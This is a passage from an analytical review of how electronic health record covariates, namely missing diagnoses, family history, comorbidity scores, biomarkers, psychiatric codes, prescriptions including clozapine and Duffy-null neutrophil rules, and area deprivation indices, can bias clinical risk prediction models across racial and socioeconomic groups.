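*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviewed 17 US studies, including a study of two models that predict asthma attacks in children. In the training data, asthma severity was missing from the records of 41% of the poorest group, as judged by their housing, and 24% of the others. The average of the false negative and false positive rates was 35% higher in the poorest group for one model and 25% higher for the other.

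Razzano concludes that gaps in the records drive the bias, but the evidence is weak. The test included only 15 children from the poorest group, eight of whom had an attack. The simpler model detected three of the eight, or 38%, compared with 59% among the other children, and one more detection would have raised the figure to 50%. That model's five inputs also did not include severity. In contrast, the models that predict childhood obesity in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* performed slightly better for African American patients and for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, than for patients overall.

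Teeple and colleagues tested the effect of missing diagnoses more directly, using 61,782 visits to the emergency department at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Their triage model predicts hospital admission, emergency procedures, and death or intensive care. It does not use race, but it does use the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's conditions. The researchers replaced each patient's list at arrival with the fuller list from the end of the visit and ran the predictions again.

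The fuller problem lists raised the model's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, with no significant difference between Black and White patients. The false negative rate for admission fell from 42% to 27% in Black patients and from 39% to 23% in White patients. A few other measures changed slightly more for White patients. For example, among patients who went home, the share wrongly flagged for admission rose by 5 percentage points for White patients and 3 points for Black patients. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing problem-list entries are unlikely to cause large racial disparities in this model.

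The experiment could not restore diagnoses that nobody had made. At arrival, the list of diagnoses was empty for about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end, it was empty for 24.1% of Black patients' visits and about 20% of White patients' visits, so the researchers had filled in more for White patients. Black patients were more likely to leave without seeing a clinician (15.1% against 12.6%) or to go home from the emergency department, which left less time to update their lists. Teeple and colleagues add that the Black patients were younger and may have had fewer conditions to find, and that White patients may have come more often from other areas, with less of their history on file.

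The improvement in accuracy may also be exaggerated. Admitted patients stay longer and have more time to acquire new entries, so a fuller list partly indicates who went on to be admitted. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury, which often begin in hospital, but other entries could still indicate an admission.

High blood pressure was one of the model's ten most important problem-list entries, and patients who had it listed were less likely to have any of the three outcomes. High blood pressure itself is very unlikely to protect people, so the entry probably identifies patients who see a doctor regularly. It was listed at 22.9% of Black patients' visits and 15.5% of White patients' visits. A model that associates the entry with lower risk will therefore lower Black patients' scores more often.

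### Family history

A family history of disease gets recorded only if a relative gets a diagnosis, the patient knows about it, and a clinician asks. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two US health systems. They were working on software that searches records for people who should have genetic counselling for cancer.

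In the Utah system, 42.8% of White patients and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on file. In the New York system, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. In both systems, English speakers were about twice as likely as Spanish speakers to have one on file. Some patients had none on file because no relative had had cancer. But Black patients were also less likely to have a family history of any disease on file (54.3% against 70.8% in Utah). The software cannot find patients whose family history is blank. Because the racial gap is much larger in Utah than in New York, the same software could miss different groups to different degrees in each system.

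In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) measured how unreliable family history affects a risk model. They used a survey that asked 77,836 adults in the southeastern US whether a parent or sibling had had colorectal cancer, and counted how many participants developed it themselves over the next ten years.

| | Black participants | White participants |
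|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for cancer with a reported family history | 0.98 | 1.74 |

White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who didn't, but among Black participants a reported family history made no difference. A model without race applied a single odds ratio of 1.26 to everyone. It underestimated risk in Black participants and overestimated it in White participants, while a model that included race was better calibrated for both.

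Zink and colleagues think under-reporting contributed to this pattern by placing some Black participants with an affected relative in the "no family history" group. However, under-reporting cannot explain most of it. If one in ten Black participants who reported no family history really had one, and it raised their odds by the same 74%, the odds ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.62. The estimate for Black participants was 0.98, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 1.29. Some participants may have wrongly reported that a relative had colorectal cancer, and such errors weaken the association much more when few people report a family history. Family history may also have been a weaker predictor in this group for some other reason.

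The pattern persisted when Zink and colleagues treated "don't know" answers differently and when they adjusted for income, education and insurance, but neither check can detect false reports. The model's underestimate for Black participants has causes besides family history. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants with similar covariates. The researchers attribute this partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment.

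### Comorbidities in atrial fibrillation

*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Stroke and Mortality Outcomes* (Essien, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied 157,332 US veterans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and no recent record of stroke. On average, Black patients were 68.0 years old at diagnosis and White patients were 73.5. The table applies the formula for linear scores to CHA2DS2-VASc, using the share of each group that qualifies for each item.

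| Item (points) | Black patients | White patients | Effect on the difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (1) | 23.9% | 13.8% | +0.10 |
| High blood pressure (1) | 80.5% | 72.0% | +0.09 |
| Diabetes (1) | 42.9% | 34.9% | +0.08 |
| Vascular disease (1) | 27.5% | 29.1% | −0.02 |
| Female sex (1) | 3.6% | 2.1% | +0.02 |
| Age 65 to 74 (1) | 38.4% | 42.8% | −0.04 |
| Age 75 or over (2) | 25.2% | 42.3% | −0.34 |

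Comorbidities raise Black patients' average score by about a quarter of a point, and their younger age lowers it by more than a third of a point. These effects nearly cancel out, and the median score is 3 in both groups. A developer who compared only the total scores would see two groups with the same risk.

Black patients had a 14% higher rate of stroke than White patients after Essien and colleagues adjusted for age, comorbidities, treatment, neighbourhood and other factors. This suggests that the same total score means a higher risk for Black patients, although it is not a direct test of the score's calibration. One possible reason is that each item is a yes-or-no question, so a patient who has had severe high blood pressure for 30 years gets the same single point as one who developed a mild form last year.

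Missing diagnoses would make the error worse. A 60-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes should score 2, but he scores 0 if nobody has diagnosed either condition, and his doctor may see no reason to prescribe a blood thinner. The veterans' health system covers most of the cost of care, so its patients are probably less likely to drop out before diagnosis than patients elsewhere in the US.

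Hospital codes can miss far more. Shih, Ledezma and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of traditional risk factors for the outcomes of atrial fibrillation*, used the discharge codes of 2,892 patients at a Chicago hospital. Only 1.6% had a code for heart failure, compared with 14.9% of the veterans. Heart failure is unlikely to be so much rarer among people who have just been in hospital, so the codes probably missed most cases.

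In the Chicago data, high blood pressure was associated with twice the odds of stroke in Black patients and three times the odds in Hispanic patients, but the association in White patients was weaker (odds ratio 1.3) and not statistically significant. CHA2DS2-VASc gives every patient one point for high blood pressure. If the difference is real, one point is too little for some groups or too much for others. But the confidence intervals overlap, and Shih and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

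In REGARDS, a national study of Black and White Americans, staff visited participants at home, measured their blood pressure and listed their medicines. *Circulating biomarkers and mortality in atrial fibrillation* (Hald, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2,260 participants with atrial fibrillation. High blood pressure, defined as a high reading or the use of blood pressure drugs, was present in 81.2% of Black participants and 60.3% of White participants, even though the Black participants were about five years younger. Because this definition includes undiagnosed people with high readings, the gap cannot be due largely to doctors looking for high blood pressure more often in Black patients. When a risk score gives points for high blood pressure, the resulting difference between Black and White patients therefore mainly reflects a real difference in health.

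### NT-proBNP

NT-proBNP is a protein the heart releases under strain, and doctors measure it in blood to help diagnose heart failure. Among REGARDS participants with atrial fibrillation, Black participants had heart failure more often than White participants (13.7% against 8.0%, judged by symptoms and medicines), but their median NT-proBNP was much lower (85 against 211 picograms per millilitre). Hald and colleagues did not adjust these medians for age. NT-proBNP rises with age and tends to be lower in people with obesity, and the Black participants were younger and heavier, so age and weight probably explain part of the gap.

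A model that uses both covariates would raise Black patients' scores because of heart failure and lower them because of NT-proBNP. The reduction could be large. When Hald and colleagues divided participants into quarters by NT-proBNP, the median Black participant fell in the second quarter and the median White participant in the third. After adjustment for other risk factors, the death rate was 1.7 times as high in the second quarter as in the lowest, and 2.8 times as high in the third.

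Whether the lower scores would be wrong depends on the risk that a given level indicates in each group. The association between NT-proBNP and death did not differ significantly by race, so a doubling of the level raised risk by a similar proportion in Black and White participants. But if Black patients die more often than White patients with the same level, a model without race will still underestimate their risk. Diagnoses can also be affected. If Black patients with heart failure tend to have lower levels, hospitals that use one cut-off to decide who needs a heart scan will miss more cases in Black patients, who will then lack the heart failure code as well.

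### Schizophrenia and mood disorders

Clinicians diagnose schizophrenia from what patients say and do, because no blood test or scan can confirm it. A schizophrenia code therefore depends more on judgement than a diabetes code does. In a sample of 1,155 visits to US doctors' offices for schizophrenia and related disorders, *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* found that Black patients accounted for 24% of those with schizophrenia and 26% of those with an unspecified psychosis. Black people make up about 14% of the US population.

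One explanation is misdiagnosis. Mania can cause delusions, and people with schizophrenia can have mood symptoms, as *Racial differences in pathways to care preceding first episode mania or psychosis* notes, so a clinician can mistake bipolar disorder for schizophrenia. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* suggests that US clinicians make this mistake more often with Black patients. It notes that national surveys find few racial differences in how common bipolar disorder is, though the surveys include too few cases to be conclusive.

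*The weaponization of medicine* illustrates how such errors could arise. A patient says that people are out to get him. A White psychologist interprets this as a paranoid delusion, while a Black psychologist finds the remark reasonable because the police have stopped the patient seven times in a month.

In the UK, there is stronger evidence that psychosis really is more common in some Black groups. In *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* (2021), Oduola, Das-Munshi and colleagues searched the records of mental health services in two south London boroughs from 2010 to 2012. They read 9,109 records and used a standard checklist of psychotic symptoms, rather than diagnosis codes, to identify 558 people with a first episode. They compared the results with ÆSOP, a study that used face-to-face assessments in the same area in 1997–1999.

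| New cases per 100,000 people a year | 1997–1999 | 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| White British | 20.2 | 44.3 |
| Black Caribbean | 140.8 | 100.4 |
| Adjusted rate ratio, Black Caribbean to White British | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Adjusted rate ratio, Black African to White British | 4.1 | 3.5 |

Most of the fall in the Black Caribbean ratio came from the White British rate more than doubling. If that rate had stayed at 20.2, the later Black Caribbean rate would still have been about five times as high. Oduola and colleagues suggest that rising unemployment among White British patients and stronger cannabis may have contributed to the increase, and that better social networks may have protected Black Caribbean people. The two studies found cases in different ways, which could account for some of the change, but it is hard to see why a switch to electronic records would raise the rate in one group and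 lower it in another.

Poverty does not seem to explain the British differences. After adjusting for socioeconomic status and neighbourhood deprivation, *Ethnic Minority Status, Age-at-Immigration and Psychosis Risk in Rural Environments* found that rates in eastern England were about four times as high among Black African people, and nearly five times as high among Black Caribbean people, as among White British people.

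Mood disorders misdiagnosed as schizophrenia cannot explain all of the excess either. If British clinicians were just calling bipolar disorder schizophrenia, recorded bipolar disorder should be less common in Black patients. *Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders in Caribbean-born migrants and their descendants* reports that the ÆSOP study found bipolar disorder eight times as common in the Black Caribbean group as in the White British group, and psychotic depression three times as common. Two older studies, however, found no such excess of psychotic mood disorders.

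Routes into care may also distort the figures. Early British studies counted hospital admissions, and if clinicians admit Black patients more readily, these counts exaggerate the difference. Later studies included patients treated in the community and still found large differences. *Prevalence of psychosis in black ethnic minorities in Britain* argues that population surveys would help, since they can find people who never reach a clinic, but psychosis is rare enough that even large surveys contain few cases. The US and British evidence is compatible, since misdiagnosis and higher incidence probably both occur in both countries. Misdiagnosis may account for much of the US pattern, and higher incidence for much of the British one.

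Whatever mix of causes leads groups to receive schizophrenia codes at different rates also affects a model that uses the code as an input. If the illness is really more common in a group, the group's higher average score is correct. If White patients with psychosis are less likely to reach psychiatric services, the absence of a code is weaker evidence that they don't have the illness, as it was for group B in the diabetes example.

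Misdiagnosis has a different effect, which a calibration check may not reveal. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a schizophrenia code. The code is right for 90 patients in group A and 70 in group B, and the others have bipolar disorder. If the outcome occurs in 20% of people with schizophrenia and 10% of people with bipolar disorder, the rate among coded patients is 19% in group A and 17% in group B. A model that predicts 18% for all of these patients is off by only one percentage point in each group. But its prediction is nearly twice the true risk for the misdiagnosed patients, and group B has three times as many of them.

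A developer could look for such errors by having trained reviewers apply a symptom checklist to a sample of records, which is how Oduola and colleagues looked for cases. Their reviewers agreed well about who had psychosis. Checking records this way corrects a wrong code when the notes describe the symptoms accurately, but not when the clinician recorded a reasonable fear of the police as a delusion.

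## What a medication record tells a model besides drug exposure

Before a prescription appears in a patient's record, a doctor has to diagnose an illness, decide that it needs a drug and choose one. If the data come from pharmacies, the patient also has to collect the drug. A model that uses prescriptions as covariates therefore receives information about the illness, its severity, the patient's access to care, the doctor's habits and the patient's behaviour, as well as drug exposure. All of these can differ between demographic groups.

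### From illness to prescription

The effects of antipsychotics are hard to separate from the habits of the people who take them. The drugs can cause weight gain and diabetes, which raise the risk of heart disease. But *Development and external validation of machine learning approaches for risk prediction* (Nielsen, Dobrosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with schizophrenia who take antipsychotics can have better heart health than those who take none. The likely reason is that they live more healthily and are more likely to take their other medicines, such as statins. Even if a model's coefficient for antipsychotics is close to zero, the drugs may still be harming the heart, because these better habits can offset the harm in the data.

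Prescriptions also depend on where a patient lives. Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people whom other antipsychotics have not helped. *Declines and pronounced state-level variation in clozapine use among Medicare patients* reports that its use varied about nine-fold between US states from 2015 to 2020. Earlier research found that the strongest predictor of starting clozapine was living in a county where doctors had often prescribed it. Because counties differ racially, a clozapine entry can help a model infer a patient's race even if every doctor treats Black and White patients alike.

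Pharmacy data show what patients bought, which may differ from what they took. *Neural network analysis of the contribution of psychotropic prescription sequences* (Vidal, Sedki and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about a fifth of people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia do not take their medicines as prescribed when they are out of hospital. The study's French insurance claims also omit drugs given in hospital, so a patient who spends a month on a ward can seem to have stopped treatment.

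### Confounding by indication

Doctors prescribe drugs to people who are ill, and prescribe more to those who are sicker. When the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome, epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication. Valproate prevents seizures, but Vidal and colleagues found that patients on higher doses had more of them. This is probably because doctors prescribe higher doses to patients who are more likely to have seizures.

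Confounding by indication can make a treated patient look riskier than an untreated patient with the same disease. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely. Without treatment, 4% of the mild group and 20% of the severe group would have a heart attack, and a drug halves both risks. Doctors treat 450 of the severe patients and 50 of the mild ones. Heart attacks then occur in 46 of the 500 treated patients (9.2%) and 28 of the 500 untreated patients (5.6%). A doctor who concluded from these figures that the drug was dangerous and took patients off it would double their risk.

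This need not be a problem for a model that only predicts risk. If the records do not include severity, the prescription is a useful sign of it. But the prescription becomes a misleading sign when doctors treat equally ill people differently. In the table, group A is the population just described. Group B has the same mix of mild and severe disease, but fewer of its severe cases get the drug.

| | Group A | Group B |
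|---|---|---|
| Severe cases on the drug | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Mild cases on the drug | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Heart attacks among treated patients | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Heart attacks among untreated patients | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Heart attacks in the whole group | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average predicted risk | 8.5% | 8.3% |

A model that uses only the prescription predicts a 9% risk of heart attack for every treated patient and 8% for every untreated patient, because those are the rates across both groups combined. Group B is as ill as group A, gets less treatment and has more heart attacks, but its average predicted risk is lower. The largest error is for the 250 people in group B with severe, untreated disease, whose predicted risk is 8% and actual risk is 20%.

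### Drugs that doctors choose by race

Some guidelines have recommended different drugs for patients of different races, which puts information about race directly into the prescription record. In 2019 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, advised that patients with high blood pressure but not type 2 diabetes start on a calcium channel blocker if they are 55 or over, or if they are of Black African or African-Caribbean origin at any age. Other patients with high blood pressure should start on an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker. The 2017 guideline from US heart organisations recommended that most Black adults start on a calcium channel blocker or a thiazide-type diuretic, while other adults could also start on an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker.

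Under the NICE advice, a calcium channel blocker prescription reveals little about the ethnicity of a 70-year-old but a good deal about that of a 45-year-old without diabetes. Suppose 5% of patients under 55 are of Black African or African-Caribbean origin, and 70% of them start on this drug, compared with 15% of other patients in the age group. About 20% of the younger patients starting on it would then be Black, four times their share of the age group. A proxy test that ignored age would underestimate how much the drug reveals. Developers may go on using records made under this advice for years after it changes.

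PREVENT's only input about blood pressure drugs is whether the patient takes one, so the choice of drug does not affect its prediction. A model trained on full prescription lists could use that choice.

A prescription for isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine is a stronger proxy for race. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a pill combining the two drugs for heart failure in patients who identify as Black, after a trial that enrolled only Black patients. The 2022 US heart failure guideline recommends the combination for Black patients who still have marked symptoms on standard treatment. Doctors can also give it to other patients who cannot take the standard drugs, so the prescription does not prove that a patient is Black. It is also a sign of advanced heart failure, so a developer who deleted it to hide race would lose information about how ill the patient is.

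### Statins started during follow-up

Treatment that begins after the prediction can also distort a model. Doctors use PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations to decide whether to prescribe a statin, so they need to know the patient's risk without one. But many people in the data used to build or test such equations start a statin during the ten years of follow-up, and some avoid a heart attack as a result.

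If *r* is the risk without treatment, *s* the share of patients who take a statin during follow-up and *e* the proportion by which the drug cuts their risk, the observed risk is

*r* × (1 − *s* × *e*)

Suppose the untreated risk is 10% in two groups and statins cut it by 30%. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B take them, 8.2% of group A and 9.4% of group B will have a heart attack or stroke. A model trained on group A would predict 8.2% for both groups, which is too low for group B and for anyone in either group who is deciding whether to start a statin. Under the same assumptions, a patient with an untreated risk of 5.5% would get an estimate of 4.5%, just below the 5% threshold for starting treatment in the current US guideline.

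*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) compared the two sets of equations in 193,885 adults without diabetes or cardiovascular disease from one US health system. Over ten years, 6,528 of them had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The two sets ranked patients about equally well, scoring 0.723 and 0.725 on a version of AUROC that accounts for follow-up time.

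| Estimated ten-year risk | Observed risk, Pooled Cohort Equations, all patients | Observed risk, PREVENT, all patients | Observed risk, PREVENT, patients who took no statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 7.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| 7.5% to under 10% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

In the whole population, PREVENT was fairly accurate and the older Pooled Cohort Equations greatly overestimated risk. Among patients who took no statin, PREVENT underestimated risk and the older equations came closer. That makes sense, because the older equations rely on studies that began when few people took statins. A developer who checked only the whole population would prefer PREVENT, though it is less accurate at predicting risk without a statin, which is what doctors want to know when deciding whether to prescribe one.

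The true error is probably smaller than the table suggests. The figures in the first row are consistent only if statin users had a risk at least 37% lower than non-users with similar estimates, but in trials statins usually cut risk by about a quarter to a third. People who take statins may be healthier in other ways. Someone who has a heart attack in the second year also has less time to start a statin beforehand than someone who stays well for ten years, so early heart attacks will accumulate among non-users unless the analysis corrects for this.

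The same reasoning applies to any group with less access to statins. PREVENT would underestimate the group's risk even if its members' blood pressure, cholesterol and other covariates were accurate, because the equations reflect the treatment rate in the population they were derived from.

### Racial differences in antipsychotic prescribing

In psychiatry, the choice of drug differs by race even where no guideline recommends a difference. *Unraveling ethnic disparities in antipsychotic prescribing among patients with psychosis* (Wang, Codling and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 16,308 patients at a south London mental health service. Among patients on an antipsychotic, the odds of taking clozapine were 29% lower for Black patients than for White patients, and the odds of receiving a long-acting injection, which releases the drug over several weeks, were 29% higher. These figures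 are adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, length of illness, time in hospital, cannabis use, neighbourhood and other factors.

The difference in clozapine use was larger in New York's Mount Sinai hospital system, where Medina, Akinkunmi and colleagues (2024) studied 9,104 patients with schizophrenia for *Differences in schizophrenia treatments by race and ethnicity*. Black patients had 60% lower odds of a clozapine prescription than White patients, and Hispanic patients had 55% lower odds. Black patients also had 52% higher odds of receiving haloperidol, an older antipsychotic, and were less likely to receive several SSRIs. The SSRI difference matters for models that predict bleeding on those drugs.

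Some of these differences extend beyond schizophrenia. Among the 18,755 New York patients with bipolar disorder, Black patients had 68% lower odds than White patients of receiving lamotrigine, a mood stabiliser, and were more likely to receive an antipsychotic. A model given the whole prescription list could combine these differences to infer race, as with the 20 weak covariates described earlier.

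A record of a long-acting injection also reflects a doctor's opinion of the patient. Wang and colleagues note that doctors often choose injections when they think a patient will not take tablets. If doctors form this opinion more readily about Black patients, a model that associates injections with relapse will give Black patients higher scores partly because of the doctors' opinions. The Black patients in south London had also spent more time in hospital. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences in how ill the patients were may remain.

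The evidence on high doses is weaker. *Prescribing of antipsychotics for people diagnosed with severe mental illness*, which covers UK primary care from 2000 to 2019, found higher average doses in every ethnic minority group than among White people. But it did not adjust for other characteristics, and doses were also higher for people who were younger, lived in poorer areas or had schizophrenia. Medina and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, insurance and other diagnoses. They found no racial differences in the maximum dose for schizophrenia, but they found higher doses of several antipsychotics among non-White patients with bipolar disorder or depression.

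A drug indicates different things about a patient's background in different countries. *Real-world antipsychotic prescribing pathways and treatment modifications in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* examined one institution in the United Arab Emirates with patients of 120 nationalities. Long-acting injections were most common among Middle Eastern patients and least common among South Asian patients.

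### Clozapine and the neutrophil count

One reason for the racial gap in clozapine use is a safety rule based on blood counts from White people. *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine*, a UK guideline by Murtough, Stellakis and colleagues (2026), reports that about 30% of people with schizophrenia do not respond to other antipsychotics and that clozapine helps 50–60% of them. But in about 0.4% of people who take it, clozapine almost eliminates neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and the resulting infections can be fatal. Doctors therefore test patients' blood regularly and stop the drug if the neutrophil count falls too low.

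Many healthy people have a neutrophil count that looks low by these standards because they have the Duffy-null blood type. They inherited two copies of a variant in the *ACKR1* gene, so their red blood cells lack a protein that other people's have. Experiments in mice suggest that its absence makes neutrophils more likely to leave the blood for other tissues, so the total number in the body may be normal. People with this blood type do not get more infections than others, and clozapine is no more likely to destroy their neutrophils.

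About 80% of people of African ancestry and 25% of people of Middle Eastern ancestry are Duffy-null, compared with about 1% of people of European or East Asian ancestry. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias. Developments, genetics, ethnicity and disparity* notes that the UK's normal range for neutrophils came from people of White European ancestry.

Regulators now set lower limits for patients known to be Duffy-null. The US figures below come from the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025) for clozapine, and the others from Murtough and colleagues.

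| Neutrophils per microlitre of blood | Most patients | Patients known to be Duffy-null |
|---|---|---|
| US: minimum to start clozapine | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| US: pause treatment | Below 1,000 | Continue, with more tests |
| US: stop treatment | Below 500 | Below 500 |
| European Union: minimum to start | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| European Union: stop treatment | Below 1,000 | Below 500 |
| UK: stop treatment | Below 1,500 | Below 1,000 |

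A patient with a neutrophil count of 1,200 would continue taking clozapine in the US. In the UK, the same patient would have to stop unless a doctor had established that they were Duffy-null. If a second count the next day is also too low, the patient goes on a national register and must not restart clozapine under its licence.

Doctors often do not know that a patient has the condition. In one large London service, patients waited an average of 8.8 years for the diagnosis. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* cites a study in which 24% of patients on long-term clozapine had the condition without a diagnosis. In a six-month trial of clozapine in patients of African descent, the neutrophil count fell temporarily below the normal range in 65 of 199 Duffy-null patients (33%) and 3 of 50 other patients (6%). Each fall can interrupt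 treatment, and patients who stop clozapine have higher risks of relapse and suicide.

Using data on ethnicity rather than blood tests, Murtough and colleagues estimate that 8.5% of people on the UK register are Duffy-null, compared with 3.9% of the UK population. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the neutrophil rule, because Black people in the UK have higher rates of psychosis and so make up a larger share of the patients who need clozapine. The rule is also unlikely to explain the whole racial gap in clozapine use. The US has had lower limits for Duffy-null patients since October 2015. FDAnews' *FDA Clarifies Prescribing Information for Antipsychotic Drug Clozapine* reported that the change allowed patients who had been ineligible because of the condition to start the drug. Doctors may still fail to recognise the condition, and they may offer clozapine less often to Black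 patients for other reasons.

The US has since relaxed its clozapine rules further. An FDA programme used to require a recent neutrophil count before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers heard that the programme sometimes caused life-threatening gaps in treatment, and they voted 14–1 to end key parts of it (Psychiatric News, *FDA announces elimination of clozapine*, 2025). The FDA stopped enforcing the programme in February 2025 and formally ended it on 13 June (FDA, 2025). The agency still recommends weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the next six and monthly tests after that, but patients can now get the drug without a recent result.

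Doctors reserve clozapine for illness that has resisted other drugs, so a clozapine entry is a sign of severe schizophrenia. A Duffy-null patient whose doctor refused or stopped the drug because of these rules may be just as ill but lacks the entry, so a model that uses it as a sign of severity will underestimate their risk. Such patients correspond to the untreated severe cases in group B.

A model that predicts harm from clozapine could make a different error. If doctors record a Duffy-null patient's ordinary neutrophil count as a reaction to the drug, the model will associate African ancestry, or proxies for it, with a dangerous side effect. Its warnings would then discourage doctors from prescribing clozapine to the same patients the old rules excluded. Adding race to the model would be a poor remedy, because about a fifth of people of African ancestry are not Duffy-null and some White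 people are. Murtough and colleagues recommend offering a genetic test to everyone who starts clozapine, whatever their ethnicity.

### Psychiatric models that use prescriptions

*Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) is an early fairness audit in psychiatry. It used data from 3,192 admissions to a psychiatric department in Utrecht, the Netherlands, between 2011 and 2021. The audited model predicted whether a patient would receive benzodiazepines, which are addictive drugs for anxiety and insomnia, after the first 14 days in hospital. Its inputs included the dose during those 14 days, diagnoses, ward, violent incidents, age and gender.

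The logistic regression, the simpler of two versions, had a demographic parity gap of 11 percentage points between men and women. Mosteiro and colleagues call this bias because they think gender should play no role in prescribing these drugs. The equal opportunity gap was only about 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points across the five test runs. Much of the 11-point gap may therefore reflect a real difference in how often men and women received the drugs. The label can't show whether that difference was justified, because it records doctors' decisions.

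The researchers then tried reweighing, which gives some training records more weight than others so that gender and the outcome are no longer correlated. The parity gap fell from 11 to 7 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Because gender was an input throughout, the audit cannot show how large the gap would be in a model that was not given gender. Earlier doses, diagnoses and the choice of ward could still have carried some of gender's effect in such a model.

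Nielsen and colleagues used prescriptions to stand in for missing measurements. They built models to predict cardiovascular disease within five years in people with schizophrenia and related disorders, using national registers that covered 48,818 people in Sweden and 31,225 in Denmark. The registers do not contain blood pressure, cholesterol or weight, so the researchers used a diagnosis or a prescription as a sign of high blood pressure, high cholesterol or obesity.

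With these established risk factors alone, the AUROC was 0.730 in Sweden and 0.684 in Denmark. Adding psychiatric diagnoses, psychiatric drugs, hospital stays and social variables raised it to 0.748 and 0.721. Antipsychotics, antidepressants and mood stabilisers were among the most useful additions. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the crude measures of the established risk factors may partly explain the improvement. Adding psychiatric diagnoses did not improve an earlier model that used actual cholesterol and blood pressure readings. The psychiatric drugs may therefore have helped because they provided information about weight, smoking or blood pressure that the registers missed.

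If so, the model will be least accurate for people whose illnesses doctors have neither diagnosed nor treated. At a threshold of 10%, the Swedish model flagged 68% of the people who went on to develop cardiovascular disease. But the outcome label included prescriptions for heart drugs as well as diagnoses, so undetected disease could be missing from both the covariates and the outcome.

The models performed similarly for men and women. In Denmark, they detected a larger share of cases in people under 50 but were wrong more often when they flagged someone in that age group. The subgroup checks covered only sex and age, although the candidate covariates included foreign background and low income. The researchers gave missing values their own category, partly because family history was often unavailable for people born abroad, so a missing family history could also act as a proxy for foreign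 birth. The Swedish model worked about as well in Denmark as the Danish one did, but this does not show that it would work in a country where access to care is less equal.

Prescriptions alone predict much less. Vidal and colleagues studied 87,182 French adults with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, on 18 months of the patients' psychiatric prescriptions. Half of the patients had a hospital stay involving at least one of nine problems that psychiatric drugs can cause, such as pneumonia, seizures or constipation. The researchers matched each of them with a hospital patient of the same age and sex, and with similar illnesses, who had none of these problems.

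The network's average AUROC was 0.60, and a random forest, a simpler type of model, did no better than chance. Matching made the task harder by removing differences in age, sex and general health that would otherwise have helped prediction. The outcome was also a poor measure of harm from drugs, because most cases probably had other causes. Over ten years, 27% of the French patients had one of the nine problems in hospital, whereas another study found that only 1.4% of psychiatric patients went into hospital because of a drug reaction.

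For seven of the nine problems, the most influential covariate was a previous hospital stay rather than any drug. Higher doses of diazepam, a benzodiazepine, were associated with seizures and movement disorders, but doctors prescribe benzodiazepines to treat these conditions. Vidal and colleagues conclude that the network could help researchers form hypotheses about which drugs cause harm, but would be of little use in prescribing software.

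## Income, insurance and neighbourhood as predictors

Income, insurance and address affect whether a patient sees a doctor, gets a diagnosis and collects a prescription, so they influence most of the covariates described so far. Some models also use them directly as predictors. A socioeconomic variable can improve a prediction because poverty and bad housing make people ill, or because it identifies people who are already ill. But in the US, income, insurance and address all differ by race, so each can also be a proxy for race.

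How much a socioeconomic variable adds to a risk model depends on what the model already contains. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,998 Black and White adults from Baltimore, 39% of them in or near poverty. After adjustment for age and sex, people who were poor, had not finished high school, did not own their home or had no job were all more likely to die of cardiovascular disease within ten years. After further adjustment for PREVENT's predicted risk, only unemployment was still clearly associated with cardiovascular death, with a death rate 3.4 times as high. Much of the effect of poverty probably comes through smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure, which PREVENT already includes.

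Unemployment may be more a sign of illness than a cause of it. About half of the unemployed participants said they were out of work because of disability or poor health. Adding unemployment to PREVENT raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79, but there were only 53 cardiovascular deaths, so the gain could be due to chance.

### How an area index is built

Few medical records include a patient's income, but nearly all include an address, which an area index converts into a score. The index's developers combine figures for each area from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, into one number that applies to everyone who lives there. The Social Deprivation Index combines seven measures: poverty, education, employment, renting, overcrowding, single-parent households and lack of a car. PREVENT uses this index divided into tenths, from 1 (least deprived) to 10 (most deprived).

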